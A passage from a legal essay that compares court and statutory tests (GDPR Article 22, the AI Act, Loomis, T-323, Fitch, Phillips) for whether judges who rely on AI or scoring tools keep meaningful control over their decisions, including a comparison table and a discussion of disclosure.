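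The case is a weak guide to what other courts will do, because a federal trial court's decision does not bind other judges and nobody argued the other side well. In its *Order to Show Cause* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada counted at least ten federal suits by Phillips over alleged misconduct connected with the state courts, none of them successful, and asked why it should not restrict him from filing more.

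Keeping immunity is probably still the right result. If delegation removed it, every losing party could sue the judge and demand to inspect the judge's computer to find out how much AI had contributed. Judicial independence is meant to prevent that kind of pressure. But the immunity test is useless for detecting a judge who only approves outputs, because it classifies an act by its type, and a ruling in a pending case is a judicial act regardless of who or what produced the reasoning.

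### Comparing the tests

Trying each test on a judge who signs a sound-looking draft without reading it gives these results:

| Test | What matters | Would it catch the unread signature? | Must the judge be able to examine the grounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR and SCHUFA | Whether decisions follow the score in practice | Only as part of a pattern across many cases | No, but the person affected can ask for information about them |
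| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | Whether somebody is able to oversee the system | No, if the judge had the opportunity to check | Partly: the judge must be able to interpret the output |
| *Loomis* | Whether other factors support the sentence | No, if the draft lists such factors | No: the method may stay secret |
| T-323 | Whether the tool replaced the judge's reasoning | Yes, if there is evidence of how the judge worked | Partly: judges should verify what the tool produces |
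| *Fitch* | Whether the judge can fairly continue with the case | Only if the draft contains visible errors | No, although the judge must explain why a corrected order stands |
| *Phillips* | Whether the act is a normal judicial function | No | No |

The tests correspond to different meanings of control. Legal power alone satisfies the immunity test in *Phillips*. SCHUFA and *Loomis* concern influence on the outcome, which they measure by how much weight the output had. This measure can give odd results if control means understanding the grounds for a decision. A judge who studies a well-tested score, understands its limitations and gives it great weight for good reasons may breach the limits in *Loomis*, while a judge who glances at a score without understanding it complies if he or she mentions it only in passing.

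A few legal standards do concern the grounds themselves. In a separate opinion, Abrahamson wanted judges to reason on the record about a tool's strengths and weaknesses. In *Ligue des droits humains*, a case about passenger data, the CJEU required that a reviewing court be able to examine the criteria and the programs behind a match. The German court presidents read their constitution as requiring a judge to question a system's parameters and results before adopting its suggestion, but no court has yet applied that interpretation to a judge's use of a language model.

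The rights to an explanation under Article 22 and Article 86 belong to the person affected, not the judge. A prisoner who used them might learn more about the 62% than the judge knew when signing the refusal. If the law gave the prisoner this information before the hearing, the prisoner's lawyer could put it to the judge in time to affect the decision.

Every test that applies after a ruling depends on somebody knowing that the judge used a system. Loomis knew because the scores were in his sentencing report, and the Colombian court knew because Padilla had printed his questions. In Mississippi, the opposing lawyers recognised that parts of the order were false and had kept a copy. Phillips had to guess from a heading that a system had been used. The refusal in the release case mentions neither the score nor the draft, and it contains no obvious mistakes. Unless the court has to disclose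 what the judge received, the prisoner has nothing to put before an appeal court.
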